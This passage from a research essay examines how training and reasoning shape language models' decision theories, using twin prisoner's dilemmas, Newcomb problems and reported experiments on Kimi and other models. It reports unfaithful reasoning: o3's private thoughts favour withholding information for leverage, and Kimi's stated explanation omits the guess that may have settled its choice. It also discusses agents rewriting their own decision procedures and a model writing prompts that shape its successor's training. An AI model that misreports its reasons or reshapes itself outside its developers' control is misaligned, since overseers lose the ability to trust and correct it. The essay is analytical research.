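which changes with pᵢ at the rate 2pⱼ − 1. Averaged over the other stories, that rate is positive exactly when the model cooperates in them more than half the time. Suppose it starts by cooperating 90% of the time in four training stories and 10% in the other two. From the position of any one story, average cooperation in the rest is then 58% or 74%, so training pushes all six towards cooperation. If the numbers of stories are reversed, the averages are 26% and 42%, and all six move towards defection. The designer could reverse the outcome without meaning to, just by writing more price wars than prediction puzzles.

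BCT would make the designer's influence more obvious, since the designer has to choose which prompt counts as clean. The fairground model one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and cuts its price against a copy. If Newcomb's problem is the clean prompt and the price war is the wrapped one, the model learns to hold its price, and if the designer swaps them, it learns to take both boxes. With sycophancy, the designer has a good reason to trust the prompt without the hint, but here neither prompt is a plain version of the other.

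The on-policy method would let the designer state the rule directly. In another of their experiments, Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes to toddlers, and withheld it from the student. Students learned to raise safety concerns unprompted, even in subjects that training hadn't covered. A designer could train a student to use EDT or CDT the same way, by putting that theory's formula in the teacher's prompt.

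Even choosing which problems to treat as related can favour a theory. If the designer requires a model that one-boxes to abstain in the smoking lesion problem as well, FDT can no longer score perfectly, because it recommends one-boxing and smoking. Requiring the same choice at both match rates would exclude EDT. Pres and colleagues also propose training a model so that its behaviour matches its own description of that behaviour. If a model's stated theory is FDT but it defects against its copy, such training could change either its choices or its description.

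The experiment should therefore include both directions of BCT, the joint score with each starting majority, and a control that trains on the model's own answers without comparing them. If the model's choices in the four unused stories changed to match those in the trained ones, including in the story where the choice comes up in the middle of a longer job, that would be evidence of a merged rule. If only its choices in the six training stories changed, the model would have learned six separate corrections. If the two directions of BCT produced equal agreement but opposite choices, that would confirm that the method can unify a model's habits without favouring any theory.

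A calibration term could remove some of the bad solutions, but only where there is an accepted answer to calibrate against. All three theories recommend defecting at a 60% match rate, so a designer could train on that answer without favoring any of them. This would exclude the two patterns that no theory supports. It would leave open the choice at 95%, where the theories differ.

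## Written-out reasoning as a route to a decision rule

If a designer trains a model only on cases where decision theories agree, the model is left to settle the cases where they disagree. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may do this by comparing the theories in its written reasoning.

A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of its input for the next one. If it must answer in one word, two conflicting habits can only raise or lower the probabilities of HOLD and SLASH. The stronger habit determines the answer, and the output contains no sign of the conflict. In a chain of thought, one habit can lead the model to write a principle such as "SLASH is better whatever the other stall does", and another can lead it to add "my copy will do whatever I do". Both sentences are then part of its input, so it can apply each to the payoffs,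 find that they favor different cards, and write a further step that decides between them.

A model can instead write down the first principle that comes up, apply it and stop, in which case its reasoning just expresses one habit at greater length.

### How Kimi chose a rule within one answer

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* includes the full reasoning text for the two stalls from the first training step, before training could have had much effect. The reasoning goes roughly as follows.

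1. The model works out that SLASH pays more whatever the other vendor does.
2. It notes that the other vendor is the same model and treats this as a further reason to slash, because the copy will find the same argument.
3. It wonders whether identical players might both settle on HOLD, and rejects the idea because neither can check or enforce the other's choice.
4. It reconsiders. If the two outputs always match, the only possible results are +1 each and 0 each, so HOLD is better. It mentions Newcomb's problem and "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's term for this kind of reasoning between like-minded players.
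5. After more doubts it asks, "which reasoning process do I follow?" Standard game theory says SLASH, it writes, and symmetry says HOLD.
6. It follows symmetry, partly because it thinks many similar puzzles are designed to elicit cooperation with a copy.
7. It checks whether random differences between the two runs could break the match, decides that the prompt implies identical output, and answers HOLD.

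The same fact about the copy supports SLASH at step 2 and HOLD at step 4 because the steps differ on whether the model keeps the copy's choice fixed while it considers changing its own. CDT and its rivals differ on the same point. So besides picking a card, the model identified two rules that gave different answers and chose one of them.

That choice lasted for only one answer, because the next conversation starts from the same weights and a new prompt, without the text in which the model made it. Separate answers can then be inconsistent even when each gives reasons, as Kimi's were about the LessWrong survey. In one sample from the untrained model, the answer favors EDT on the grounds that the forum's large majority for one-boxing is evidence from people who have thought carefully. In another, LessWrong is "a hive mind" and CDT is the more standard view.

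Some prompts produce the same choice every time, such as the one in which Kundu and colleagues told Kimi that the other player was 100% similar. But that prompt strongly favored one choice, so the result is weak evidence of what Kimi would do with a less explicit prompt.

### Reasoning switched on and off

If reasoning helps a model apply a principle, its choices should be more consistent when reasoning is on. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models on their ladders with reasoning on and off. A model passes a ladder if its preference for an option never falls as the option improves. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

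| | Curves that never fall, off → on | Significant upward trend, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

The gains from reasoning were large in the GPT-5.4 family, where Nano with reasoning beat the full-sized model without it. Outside that family the gains were small, and GLM-4.5 got worse. The prompt changed along with the reasoning setting. It asked for only "A" or "B" in one condition and told the model to take its time in the other.

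The right-hand column shows that upward trends became less common in all six models, including the five that passed more often. Flatter curves would explain both changes, since a flat curve counts as a pass. Reasoning may therefore have led models to give the same verdict at every step of a ladder. They may have been insensitive to the differences between steps, or they may have been following a principle. For example, a model that always puts an animal's life above a person's contentment will choose the alligator at every step.

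Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning reveals structure the model already has rather than creating it. Their evidence is that the gains were smallest on the topics where models were least coherent. On religion, GPT-5.4 went from 7% to 10%, while on life and species it went from 56% to 90%. But the religion category contains a single ladder compared with 30 statements, so the rise from 7% to 10% is one additional curve. Across the three GPT-5.4 sizes, the trend was the opposite, and the least coherent model gained the most. These results seem unable to settle whether reasoning reveals coherence or creates it.

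Reasoning may also make behaviour steadier from run to run. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had models play repeated social dilemmas with histories of different lengths in the prompt. Without reasoning, in one of the games, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 30.5% of the time at a history length of 40, but with a standard deviation of 27.6 points between runs. With reasoning, cooperation still declined, but through systematic retaliation and much less by the luck of the run. (Long reasoning can also scatter a model's errors, as the research on error incoherence found, so steadiness isn't assured.)

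### What models prefer before they reason

Choices can also fit one formula without any written reasoning. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios and made them choose with a single token. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They then fitted each model's choices to the utility function

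V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk.

Suppose one portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. Qwen 3 8B has a β of 0.0031, which gives the portfolios values of 8.45 and 9.59, so it should take the riskier one. Ministral 3 8B has a β of 0.0114, which gives them values of 4.30 and −2.20, so it should take the safer one. For the seven open-weight models, whose internal scores Buchanan and Foster could read directly, the formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in strength of preference.

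The models never preferred a portfolio that was worse on both return and risk. Preference cycles were rare except in Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.857 on transitivity, where 1 is perfect. But features that should not matter did affect the models' choices. Nine of the twelve models almost always favoured one label when the two portfolios were identical. Adding a third portfolio worse than both others shifted the odds between the original two in every model.

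So a model doesn't need to reason to behave as if it had one rule, at least in a narrow domain. Portfolios may be an easy case, because two numbers describe each option and the network needs only one trade-off between them. Happiness and alligators have no common scale, so writing out a comparison might help there.

Buchanan and Foster say they measured the preference a model brings "before it reasons", and leave open whether it survives deliberation. If it doesn't, reasoning could make the model's decision habits more scattered, because the model would have one policy for quick answers and another for considered ones. An owner who switched reasoning off to save money would get the policy for quick answers.

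### Less cooperation, but not necessarily CDT

GPT-4o already behaved this way in a study by Li and Shirado (2025), *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In their public goods game, four players each keep a sum or contribute it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally. A player who contributes $1 gets back 50 cents of it, but if all four contribute $1, each ends up with $2. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider an initial decision also cut contributions by more than half.

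Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, running 100 trials of each game. The table also includes the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say.

| | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to public good | Share given away as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
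| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defecting when the model has no reason to think that the other player decides as it does, so defection alone doesn't show a move towards CDT.

In the dictator game, the recipient makes no choice, so the decision theories agree on what to do, yet all four reasoning models gave less. At least part of the change is therefore in the models' goals rather than their decision rule. In one of the public goods trials, GPT-4o broke the problem into five steps, the last of which was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", a goal it had supplied itself. Adopting a selfish goal can lower cooperation without changing the decision rule, because a causal decision theorist who cares about the group would contribute but would stop if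 it came to care only about its own payoff.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave their models no goal. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game and could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. Out of 20 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 on average, GPT-4o 13.7 and the reasoning model o1-mini 5.4. But o3-mini's contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, so more reasoning doesn't always mean more free-riding. A selfish agent may also contribute in this game to avoid punishment, so the amounts are weak evidence about a model's decision theory.

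Repetition causes the same difficulty in a larger study by Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its rate than its reasoning ability was. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%. The Gemini 3 models mostly cooperated for nine rounds of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and always defected in the tenth. CDT can recommend this pattern, because cooperating in an early round may cause the other player to cooperate in later ones, while cooperating in the last round can't.

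Gemini 3 Flash is in that family, and it is one of the six models that cooperated fully when Kundu and colleagues described the other player as 100% similar. So it defects at the end against "another player" but cooperates with a near-copy. An EDT or FDT agent would do this if it thought an unspecified player's choice had little to do with its own, but a selfish CDT agent probably wouldn't.

The written reasons support the same conclusion. Kundu and colleagues had a language model check each reasoning text for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important justification for every model. Superrational arguments became more common as the stated similarity between players rose, reaching 96% of texts. Higher reasoning effort also brought choices closer to a formal model in which an agent expects similar players to change strategy along with it. The exception was GPT-5.4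 mini, which never cooperated. It tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not control, which looks like CDT. The general fall in cooperation looks more like textbook game theory combined with a selfish goal, and a model can have both and still cooperate with its copy.

### Whether the written reasons decide the answer

All of this assumes that the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that determine the answer. A model might instead reach its answer in some other way and write a justification that fits.

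GPT-4o's weights were the same at one step and at fifteen, so the additional text must have changed its choices. But the comparison doesn't show which sentences mattered, or whether they mattered for the reason they state.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put models in a group task in which they could help the others without giving anything up. Explicit reasoning in favour of defection, such as withholding information for leverage, appeared in 39.3% of the private thoughts that o3 wrote before acting. The figure was 0.0% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The paper acknowledges that such thoughts may rationalise a choice, but argues that their consistency across runs suggests they capture something real. However, a habit of rationalising could be just as consistent. The reasoning is still odd for a model that has settled on a decision rule, because withholding isn't a dominant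 strategy when a model loses nothing by sharing. It seems that o3 applied a habit from bargaining to a task where it had no reason to bargain.

In Kimi's transcript, the explanation addressed to the user gives only the symmetry argument and omits the guess, made in the longer text, that such puzzles are designed to elicit cooperation. Someone who read only the explanation would think Kimi had decided on principle, when that guess may have been decisive.

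The model's answers about LessWrong are ambiguous in a similar way. Before training, just over half of the samples that favoured CDT contained a negative claim about the forum that used a hostile term. This negative view of LessWrong could have led the model to favour CDT, or the model could have chosen CDT first and then criticised the forum to justify dismissing the survey.

An experimenter could use the price cards to test whether the remark about puzzle design affects the model's choice. They would take the transcript up to the question of which reasoning process to follow, delete the remark wherever it appears, and have the model continue from there a few hundred times. If the model chooses HOLD as often as it does with the remark left in, the remark didn't affect the choice. The experimenter could test the symmetry argument the same way.

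A model that picks its principle on a hunch about what answer is expected will follow different rules in different stories, even if it reasons carefully each time. A prompt that stresses "same weights, same sheet" invites reasoning from symmetry, while one about undercutting rivals may not. After reinforcement learning, Kimi called cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 18 of 20 samples, but in none of 20 when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma.

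### From a choice in each answer to a standing rule

Training on written-out reasoning could spread a decision rule from one problem to others. In reinforcement learning on reasoned answers, the reward for the final choice changes the probability of the whole text that led to it, including the sentence in which the system chose a principle. Stories about price cards, fishing nets and satellite uplinks have different names for their options, but "the other player is my copy, so we will choose alike" can appear in the reasoning for all three. An update that makes this sentence more likely in one story may make it more likely in the others. If the system gave one-word answers, training would strengthen HOLD in one story and LIMIT in another, and those updates would probably have less in common.

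The reward determines which sentence becomes more common during training. By step 70 of Kimi's training, the vendors' identity appeared in the sample text only as a reason to expect both to slash. The same inference appeared in the first transcript but was then abandoned.

Training a model on its own answers has a different effect, which depends on how the developer selects them. On the LessWrong question, training on a random sample of Kimi's answers would roughly preserve the 11.8% share that favoured CDT. If the developer instead repeatedly drew sets of eleven answers and trained on the majority view in each, CDT would win in fewer than one in a thousand sets, so the model would almost stop favouring it on that question. But the same procedure would entrench CDT on any question where it already had a clear majority. The model would answer each question more consistently but still favour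 different theories on different questions.

A model's weights can store a decision rule that operates without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios as if its β were 0.0045, and its choices on pairs it had never seen implied a β of 0.00456. They specified the target odds directly, didn't train on reasoned answers, and tested only portfolios, so this is evidence that such a rule is possible in one domain.

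There is also slight evidence that conclusions once reached by reasoning can become immediate. GPT-4o cooperated when it answered without reasoning but defected after reasoning, whereas the modern models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected even without reasoning. Training on reasoned answers might have caused this, but so might a change in the other training data, and nobody outside the developers can easily tell which.

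The ten-story test could distinguish these possibilities if a tester ran it with reasoning on and then with one-word answers, both before and after training. Suppose that with reasoning on, training raised the number of story pairs that agree from 20 to all 45. If agreement also rose for one-word answers, the rule would now be stored in the model's weights. If it stayed at 20 pairs, the model would still be working out the rule each time, and its old habits would return whenever it had no room to reason.

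## Agents that revise their own decision procedure

A model that works out a rule in each answer depends on its developer to make the rule permanent, but an agent that could edit its own decision procedure could do this itself. It could notice that its habits conflict and replace them before anyone exploited them or trained them away.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave this idea its best-known form. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argues that self-improving systems of every design will turn into expected-utility maximisers. Omohundro (2008) calls this and similar tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. The argument has four premises:

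1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work).
2. Unless an agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser, some situations will make it spend these resources for nothing, by its own values.
3. A self-improving system can examine itself and find these weaknesses before they cost it anything.
4. It will remove them whenever the repair isn't too expensive.

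The third premise distinguishes self-revision from market pressure and natural selection. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, coming back every day for a month. Evolution could remove that weakness only if generations of birds lived among shiny bumpers. A self-improving system would look in advance for situations that expose its weaknesses.

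Looking ahead also makes a general rule more attractive. An owner who has seen one loss can patch one habit, but a system that considers every loss it might suffer faces too many cases to patch separately. However, a few broad safeguards may require even less work than a general rule. The second premise also has the weakness that Thornley found in the money-pump arguments, since an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid sure losses by remembering what it has turned down.

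The fourth premise assumes that the system wants to change itself. Omohundro (2009) mentions in *AGI-08 Talk* that people spend $8 billion a year on self-improvement. But *AI prediction case study 5* treats humans as a counterexample, because they don't maximise expected utility and seldom try to become more rational. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that self-improvement is less likely than most models of AI risk assume. Omohundro also expects systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything, because a rewrite that subtly altered a system's goals could make all its later behaviour bad by its present standards.

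Omohundro also expects these agents to write their goals down explicitly. A machine that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each game matters, and he notes that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between rational parts. The fairground model fits that description, since it has one habit that makes sense for prediction puzzles and another for ordinary competitors. His argument doesn't show which habit should give way to the other.

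### Which habit judges the revision?

Grace has asked whether an incoherent agent has more reason to become coherent than to stay as it is or become less coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, whatever else it owns. It would swap an apple for $2, then swap one of those dollars for another apple, ending up with an apple and $1. It would be equally willing to reverse both swaps. Judging by these trades, the agent values an apple the same as an apple and $1, so it can't count the loss of a dollar as a reason to become coherent.

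Grace isn't sure that incoherence always spreads this far, and she observes that people seem to become more coherent over time. They may do this by judging their conflicting preferences against ones that aren't in conflict, such as a dislike of wasting money. An agent that revises its decision procedure may have no such neutral standard, because it would use that procedure to compare the options.

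Suppose the fairground model can rewrite how it treats copies that are already running and boxes that predictors have already filled. If it evaluates the rewrite with its causal habit, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead of one-boxing, and SLASH comes out 1 ahead of HOLD in each price war. If it uses its evidential habit, and predictions and copies match its choices 99% of the time, one-boxing comes out $979,000 ahead and HOLD 0.96 ahead. Whichever habit the model uses, it would choose to apply that habit to both kinds of case. The result may therefore depend on whether the request for a revision mentions predictors or prices, since that could determine which habit the model uses.

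The two habits could also bargain. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on a site of technical explanations, mentions a suggestion by Nozick that an agent could average the causal and evidential values of each act. If the evidential habit has weight w, the averaged rule gives these results:

| | Evidential gain | Causal loss | Worth doing if |
|---|---|---|---|
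| One-boxing | $979,000 | $1,000 | w > 0.001 |
| HOLD against a copy | 0.96 | 1 | w > 0.51 |

At equal weights, the model takes one box and cuts its price, as before. Any weight between about 0.1% and 51% would lead to the same two choices. The model would now follow one rule that also covers new problems, but nobody could tell from these two choices that anything had changed.

### Reinterpreting narrow values as cases of a broad one

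*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to decide by one standard, by learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Relativity similarly made Newton's mechanics a special case. In ethics, someone may value honesty, kindness and fairness for their own sake and later come to see all of them as ways of increasing people's welfare. The new value covers cases that the old ones left unclear, but it also changes the old ones, because the person will now lie when lying increases welfare.

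In Ngo's account, an agent trades simplicity against conservatism, which means keeping its existing values. The fairground model could adopt at least two simple rules. One is "choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons like me", which fits its one-boxing and would make cutting prices against a copy a mistake. Another is "take whatever pays more, given what is already settled", which fits its price-cutting and would make one-boxing the mistake. Both rules are short, so conservatism would favour the one that preserves more of the model's existing habits. Two models that began with different habits could therefore both systematise successfully and end up with opposite rules.

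One commenter on the post objected that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z for their own sake has no reason to care instead about a simpler value W that would generate all three. In the commenter's view, discovering W would only give the agent a shortcut for planning. Ngo replied that separate values don't determine what to do when they conflict, and that a capable mind will probably have ways to notice and correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

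A second commenter questioned whether the correction has to be a general principle. An agent could instead add an exception, such as "in this situation, rule X beats rule Y". Chess players seem to improve partly by adding exceptions to the principles they learned first. The objection is serious for decision habits because an exception for copies would settle the conflict at the fair.

Ngo accepts that the account is very speculative and gives reasons why it would apply less to AI systems than to people. Even people systematise their morals much more than their taste in food. Artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains, so they may need simplicity less. Further training can also narrow values. An AI that values resources in general may end up valuing just money if it then trains only on tasks where money is the sole resource.

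### What a causal decision theorist would become

An agent that has resolved such conflicts and follows a single decision theory might still choose to replace that theory, even though it already maximises expected utility by the theory's own formula.

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at 7am and expects to face two Newcomb problems that day, with predictors who are almost never wrong. One predictor scanned the agent yesterday and has already prepared the boxes, and the other will scan it at 7:30. Because the rewrite can't affect whether the first predictor filled the opaque box, the agent assigns the same probability to that box being full however it rewrites itself. But it expects the rewrite to affect what the second predictor finds.

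| New procedure | Scanned at 7:30 | Scanned yesterday | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes from both | $1,000 | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $1,000,000q + $2,000 |
| One box from both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000,000 |
| One box for the later scan, two for the earlier | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $1,000,000q + $1,001,000 |

The last procedure beats one-boxing throughout by $1,000, whatever q is. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this successor. If yesterday's predictor foresaw this, the first opaque box is empty and the successor gets $1,001,000 in total. An agent that had followed FDT from the start would get $2,000,000.

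According to Arbital, any agents that the successor creates will keep the same 7am cut-off. By their own standards, they would gain nothing from moving it, because they already take one box whenever the scan came after 7am and regard earlier predictions as beyond their control.

A CDT agent that can't rewrite itself could constrain its later choice more crudely. In an example on Arbital, the agent pays an assistant to stand by the boxes and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. At 7am, before the scan, even a $100,000 fee would be worth paying. But at 8am, after the boxes have been prepared, the same agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away. Agents that follow logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT and UDT, don't need such threats because they already approve of the choice they will make later.

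An agent can also lose money outside Newcomb's problem because a prediction was based on its old code. In a thought experiment called retro blackmail, a blackmailer copies an agent's code and then decides whether to release a virus that would cost the agent $150 million unless it paid him $100 million. The virus would hurt him too, so he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after he copies the code but before he decides. A CDT agent won't make itself refuse, because it doesn't think the rewrite can influence a forecast based on the old code, and if the virus were released, refusing would cost it $150 million instead of $100 million. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent pays. He would not have released it if the copied code had already implied that the agent would refuse.

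The same reasoning applies to language models, which run as many instances with the same weights. If a CDT model could write one instruction for both fairground stalls, it would write HOLD, because each stall earns +1 if both hold and nothing if both slash. If it could change only its own stall's instruction while the other stall kept the old one, it would write SLASH. A CDT model that revises its own decision procedure could therefore make all its future instances cooperate with one another but still defect against an older copy.

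### What an evidential decision theorist would become

An EDT agent can treat its own rewrite as evidence about yesterday's prediction, so it will keep one-boxing for both scans. But it has a reason to change its decision procedure when it expects to learn something that would make a profitable policy look pointless.

Counterfactual mugging is the usual example. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

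0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a commitment to refuse is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, paying costs $100 and is no longer evidence of any prize, so EDT recommends refusing. An EDT agent that can rewrite itself before the toss will therefore make itself pay. If the first chance to do so comes after it has seen tails, it won't.

Arbital gives another case, in which an EDT agent would want to change its decision procedure before a letter arrives. A truthful and reliable predictor may write to a landlord that exactly one of two things is true: the building has termites, or the predictor predicted that the landlord would send it $1,000. Termites would cost the landlord $1,000,000. A landlord who follows EDT will pay after reading the letter, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor sends the letter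 whenever its claim is true. A landlord who always pays receives the letter only when the building is sound, and one who always refuses receives it only when there are termites. Both have an expected termite loss of $10,000, but the one who pays also loses an average of $990 to the predictor. An EDT agent planning ahead would therefore make itself refuse, although it would reject the same change after reading the letter.

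The table compares the two successors with an agent that followed UDT all along, on the assumption that the EDT agent treats its rewrite as evidence about earlier scans.

| Situation | CDT's successor | EDT's successor | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan after the rewrite | one box | one box | one box |
| Newcomb's problem, scan before the rewrite | two boxes | one box | one box |
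| Mugging, scan after the rewrite, toss unknown at the rewrite | pays | pays | pays |
| Mugging, scan before the rewrite, toss unknown at the rewrite | refuses | pays | pays |
| Mugging, tails already seen at the rewrite | refuses | refuses | pays |

The three agents behave identically when everything relevant happens after the rewrite. Otherwise, the behavior of the CDT agent's successor depends on when the scan took place, and that of the EDT agent's successor depends on what the agent knew when it rewrote itself. Self-revision therefore makes the agents more alike without making them all adopt the same rule. An agent that revises itself early will have fewer past scans and known results to treat differently, so its original decision theory will affect its behavior less often.

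Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that neither of two standard formulations of decision theory describes an ideal procedure for artificial systems to approximate. They look to policy selection, in which an agent chooses how to respond to every possible observation, and to a better account of what would follow if the agent's procedure gave a different output. Their argument concerns what designers should aim for. A CDT agent revising itself would stop short of that goal because it calculates that the remaining step would cost it $1,000.

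### How a present-day model could revise itself

In ordinary use, a language model can't edit its own weights. But its writing can affect the weights of a later version if people train on it, as they already do in consistency training. A model could also write the teacher's prompt for Han and colleagues' on-policy method and use it to state the decision rule its successor should follow.

People still choose the prompts, select the results and decide whether to train at all. The model also contributes one answer at a time, so each answer depends on which habit is active. If a developer asks the fairground model for sample answers about prices, it will use its causal habit to write them, and if the developer asks about predictors, it will use its evidential habit. Training on both sets would pass both habits on to the next version. If the developer asked for one principle covering both topics,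 the model would have to choose, although the wording of the request could influence which principle it picked.

Repeated rounds could also enlarge a small initial difference. Suppose a model favours EDT in 60% of its answers to some question. In each round, the developer draws sets of three answers, keeps the majority view from each set, and trains the next version to reproduce the resulting proportions. If the share favouring EDT is p, the next share is

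3p² − 2p³.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Second model | 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% | 10% | 3% |

Both models become more consistent, but they end up with opposite views. Real training wouldn't reproduce the proportions exactly, and a model that reasoned about the merits of each theory might abandon its majority view instead of repeating it.

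An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give copies of one model different written principles, some causal and some evidential. Each copy would work through six of the ten stories, revise its principle, and pass the new text to a fresh copy, forming a chain. After ten rounds, the researchers would compare the final principles and test the copies on the other four stories. They should also vary the request for a revision, mentioning prices in some chains and predictors in others. If all the chains ended with the same principle and the same choices, the model would have a preferred rule that it reaches from different starting principles. If each chain settled on a principle that depended on its starting one, revision would have made the model consistent without changing its basic approach. If the final principles depended on the wording of the request, whoever wrote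 the request would in effect have chosen the rule.

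## Which decision theory reward-based training favours

Whoever sets up a model's reinforcement learning (RL) may also unintentionally choose its decision rule. When the model plays a game against a copy of itself, its reward depends on both players' choices. The training method has to work out how much of the reward the model's own behaviour earned (credit assignment), and the decision theory that the training favours depends on how it does this.

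### One payoff, two derivatives

In the fairground dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. Suppose a model cooperates with probability s, and the other player cooperates with probability o. The model's expected payoff is

so − s(1 − o) + 2(1 − s)o = 2o − s.

If o stays fixed, the payoff falls by 1 for each unit increase in s. But if the other player is a copy whose behaviour changes with the model's, then s = o = p, and the payoff is p, which rises by 1 per unit. For example, if both start at 70% and the model moves to 80%, its payoff falls by 0.1 when the copy stays at 70% and rises by 0.1 when the copy moves too.

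Both derivatives are correct. A method that follows the derivative with the copy held fixed trains the model to defect, as CDT recommends, while a method that follows the other derivative trains it to cooperate, as EDT and FDT recommend.

### Sixteen answers from the same weights

Standard RL methods for language models treat the copy's choice as fixed. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt at every step. The researchers graded each answer by the average points its choice would earn against the other 15. They then made answers with above-average grades for the group more likely and those with below-average grades less likely.

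Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and 4 defect.

| | Points against the other 15 | Grade | Grade minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cooperator | 11 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 7 | 0.467 | −0.283 |
| Each defector | 12 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 24 | 1.6 | +0.85 |
| Group average | | 0.75 | |

Training therefore makes cooperation less likely, even though every answer would have earned 1 if all 16 had cooperated. In any group of 16 that includes both cooperators and defectors, whatever the mix, defectors earn 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than cooperators.

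Unanimous groups are the only ones that don't push the model towards either cooperating or defecting, and they can preserve an old habit for a while. If a model cooperates in 99% of its answers to a story, about 85% of its groups will contain no defections, so training on that story starts slowly. If it always cooperates there, only what it learns from other stories can change its behaviour.

A model trained this way earns less and less, which one commenter on the experiment likened to brain damage. The reply was that RL improves the model's performance against a given opponent, and by that measure the training works. Against a player who cooperates 75% of the time, a model that always defects earns 1.5, while one that cooperates 75% of the time earns 0.75. But the model is playing against its own copy, which has also learned to defect, so it ends up earning 0.

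In some of the Kimi stories, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 10 instead of 2, so a pair of copies would do best by cooperating only some of the time. If both cooperate independently with probability p, each expects 9p − 8p². This is 1 if they always cooperate and peaks at 2.53 when p is 9/16. UDT recommends the policy that is best when chosen in advance, so in those stories it would recommend defecting 44% of the time. A fall in cooperation from 100% to 56% would therefore not be a sign of CDT, but a fall to zero would be.

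### What the training did to Kimi's opinions

The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 such stories until its behaviour converged, which took 70 steps and about 36,000 answers. They adjusted only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power. The model learned to defect, which didn't surprise them. They wanted to know whether its general views on decision theory would change too.

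Across 1,000 samples, the trained model named CDT as the correct decision theory 3.4 times as often as it had before training. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. One more answer, to a question about a predictor, moved from agreeing with neither theory to agreeing only with CDT.

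| Subject of the question | Answers that moved from EDT to CDT |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | 3 |
| Predictor | 7 |
| Several parties | 8 |
| Stag hunt (cooperating pays best, but only if the others do it too) | 3 |
| Abstract question | 3 |

Only three of the 24 questions described the situation the model had trained on. The model's answers about predictors also changed, which would be unlikely if training had only added a habit of undercutting copies. This is the most direct evidence so far that rewards in one kind of story can shift a model towards a general rule.

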